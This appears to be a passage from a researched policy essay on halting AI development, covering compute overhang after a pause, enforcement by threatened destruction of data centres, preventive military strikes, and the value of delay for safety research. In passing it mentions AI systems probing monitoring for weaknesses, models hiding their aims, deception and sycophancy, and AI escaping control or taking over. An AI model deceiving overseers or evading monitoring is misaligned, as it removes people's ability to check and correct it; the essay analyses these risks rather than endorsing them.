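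A halt can also end in a burst of progress. In the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building chips. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and about 100 times more than that by 2040. The project estimates that this would make runaway progress 25 times faster if the agreement failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. Forethought calculates that a transition that would have taken a year could take two weeks after a failure in 2033, or less than a day after one in 2040. Anyone who broke the agreement could also quickly use all the algorithms it had forbidden. More countries and companies would have enough chips to break it, and each would have reason to move first if it suspected another of planning to.

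Chips would pile up during a shorter halt too. Suppose the stock grows 2.5-fold a year during a two-year halt. By the same rule, progress afterwards would be about 3.6 times faster, so a year's worth of development would take just over three months. That development would still finish about 15 months later than it would have without the halt, but people would have much less time with each new system.

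AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives reasons to expect a smaller burst of progress after a halt. Impressive systems attract researchers by making the work more exciting, so a halt would remove some of the effort behind later progress. Frightening abilities may discourage further progress, but in the essay's view the overall effect of progress is to encourage more of it. Investment in chips would probably also fall if companies could not use them for training. The essay also considers how much worse it is to get two years of progress in one jump than over two years. A jump is worse for people who need to test and adapt to each system, but those who need time to finish a theory of alignment may not mind.

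How much the burst matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a halt. Forethought calls it a small drawback if the normal course is 99% likely to end in extinction, but a serious one if the risk is 10% and a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow. Its author leans towards stopping the growth of computing power first and letting software improve slowly. That leaves less unused progress, and people could still build more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips already built. One drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Another is that larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that don't.

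### What force would add

The AI Futures Project's plan relies on a threat of force, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction, to hold the agreement together. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular permission from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country cheated, the other could destroy its computing power.

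Forethought doubts that countries would carry out the threat. They would have to detect a violation within days, perhaps while millions of AI systems were searching for weaknesses in the monitoring. The cheating country might already have copied its models elsewhere. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but this plan works only if countries are willing to attack despite that fear. They would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the economy.

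Other proposals involve using force without any agreement. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a call for the United States to prepare to attack Chinese data centres so that China could not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks.

The AI Futures Project estimates that destroying nine tenths of a rival's computing power would slow its rapid self-improvement fivefold. If 12 months of work remained, the attack would add four years, but if one month remained, it would add only four months. An early attack would therefore gain the most time, but the evidence that it was necessary would also be weakest then. Any attack would gain less time if the rival rebuilt its data centres or moved its work to secret sites, as Iraq did after the Osirak strike.

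*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, sets out the variables that affect the risk of states making such attacks. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that Burdette and Demelash find the risk greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be fast, and that the first country's lead will last.

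The two-round model from earlier shows why these beliefs matter. Let the second pot be worth V instead of 1, so that V measures how much more is at stake later. The declining side should attack when

V × (pH − pL) > cA + cB + (1 − pH)

Suppose its chance of winning would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. With V at 1, an attack is worthwhile only if the two sides' costs add up to less than 0.7. With V at 10, that limit rises to 7.9, about 11 times as high. Expecting explosive growth or a lasting lead raises V, and expecting a decisive military advantage lowers pL.

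But leaders may hold these beliefs only weakly. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a repost of the study's abstract, says uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or near the danger is. Patell and Guest rank the RAND study's estimate of the likelihood of preventive conflict over AI among the lowest. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because officials who learn how powerful AI may become might also become more willing to attack.

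Trying to stop another country's AI creates a second window problem, between states. A country that falls behind in AI, or halts alone, may want to strike its rival even if it doesn't fear AI systems themselves. The country under attack can't tell whether the attacker wants to protect humanity or to take the lead. A country that tries to impose a halt by force could therefore start the kind of war Van Evera describes, and a wartime government would be unlikely to keep its own AI projects paused.

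There is also no clear moment to attack a rival's AI project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which countries deter each other from racing by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. It argues that countries would rarely know enough about a rival's progress to justify a war, and that a rival might reach superintelligence before anyone attacked and then be able to prevent the attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the size of the gap between two countries' AI capabilities matters more than which country first crosses a particular threshold. If China's systems stay nearly as good as America's, China is unlikely to be at America's mercy. Two countries that kept the gap small by slowing down together would have less reason to attack each other.

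Nuclear weapons may make open attacks less likely. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that AGI won't let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its missiles. If leaders agree with him, they have less to fear from falling behind and much to lose by attacking. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a mistaken fear of such a first strike could still provoke an attack. Sabotage and cyberattacks are harder to deter than bombing because the victim may not know who to retaliate against.

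The collection's contributors disagree about how the speed of AI progress would affect the danger of war. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, so faster and more open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners. If Kreps is right, a long halt with poor inspection could make war between states more likely even while reducing the danger from AI. This is a reason to combine a halt with inspections.

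Governments could also try to make attacks seem unnecessary. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This could calm rivals, but it would do little about systems that escape human control. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A public promise might not be enough, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous and a later government might want different things. But Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may still prevent a war, because rivals are unsure whether AI can deliver dominance at all.

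### What the time buys

A delay reduces the danger from AI only if people use the time well. Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time even when AI systems do most of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, provides the best direct evidence of how much such systems can do. AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

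If AI agents can do this, a few months of delay could produce a lot of safety research. But the agents in the study could measure whether each method worked, and nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a very capable model is hiding its aims. Methods that work on small models may also fail on larger ones, so the study is better evidence about known faults than about the failures people fear most.

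AI systems are much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so that result is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it.

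These results suggest that people would still have to decide which proposals to pursue, and that AI agents may produce ideas faster than people can judge them. Extra months would give people more time to do so. Amodei and Bostrom both argue, in some form, for stopping late because more capable models make each month of delay more productive. The results weaken that argument, since newer models were no better at judging proposals on this test. People agreed with the labels only 77% of the time, which suggests that experts are often unsure which research is promising.

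Companies would also have to change what they do during a delay. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown, a company that shifts resources away from capability research raises the share of its computing power going to research that doesn't make AI more capable from 4% to 11%. This research would then get nearly three times as much computing power in each month of delay, as well as more months. A company that only postponed a training run would gain a few days and might spend them on better algorithms. In Gan's model, a delay without progress on safety even raises the total risk.

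Safety research doesn't have to be very productive to justify a delay. By the reasoning behind the earlier stopping rule, a month without AI's benefits is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than b/D. The required reduction for a year's delay depends on the size of the loss and on how much of the benefit people recover later:

| Loss from a catastrophe | No benefit recovered | 90% recovered |
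|---|---|---|
| 1,000 months of benefit | 1.2 percentage points | 0.12 points |
| 100 months of benefit | 12 percentage points | 1.2 points |

A cap on research would need to achieve even less than this, because people could keep using existing models. No study has measured by how many percentage points one year of safety research lowers the danger. The August results make 1.2 points seem plausible if known faults are a large part of the danger, but they give little support for 12 points.

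Governments could also use the time. Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their cap would probably be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as an international agreement. Governments would have to act quickly. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start in the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, so even with an extra year, some of the Act's powers might take effect after the systems they were meant to control already exist.
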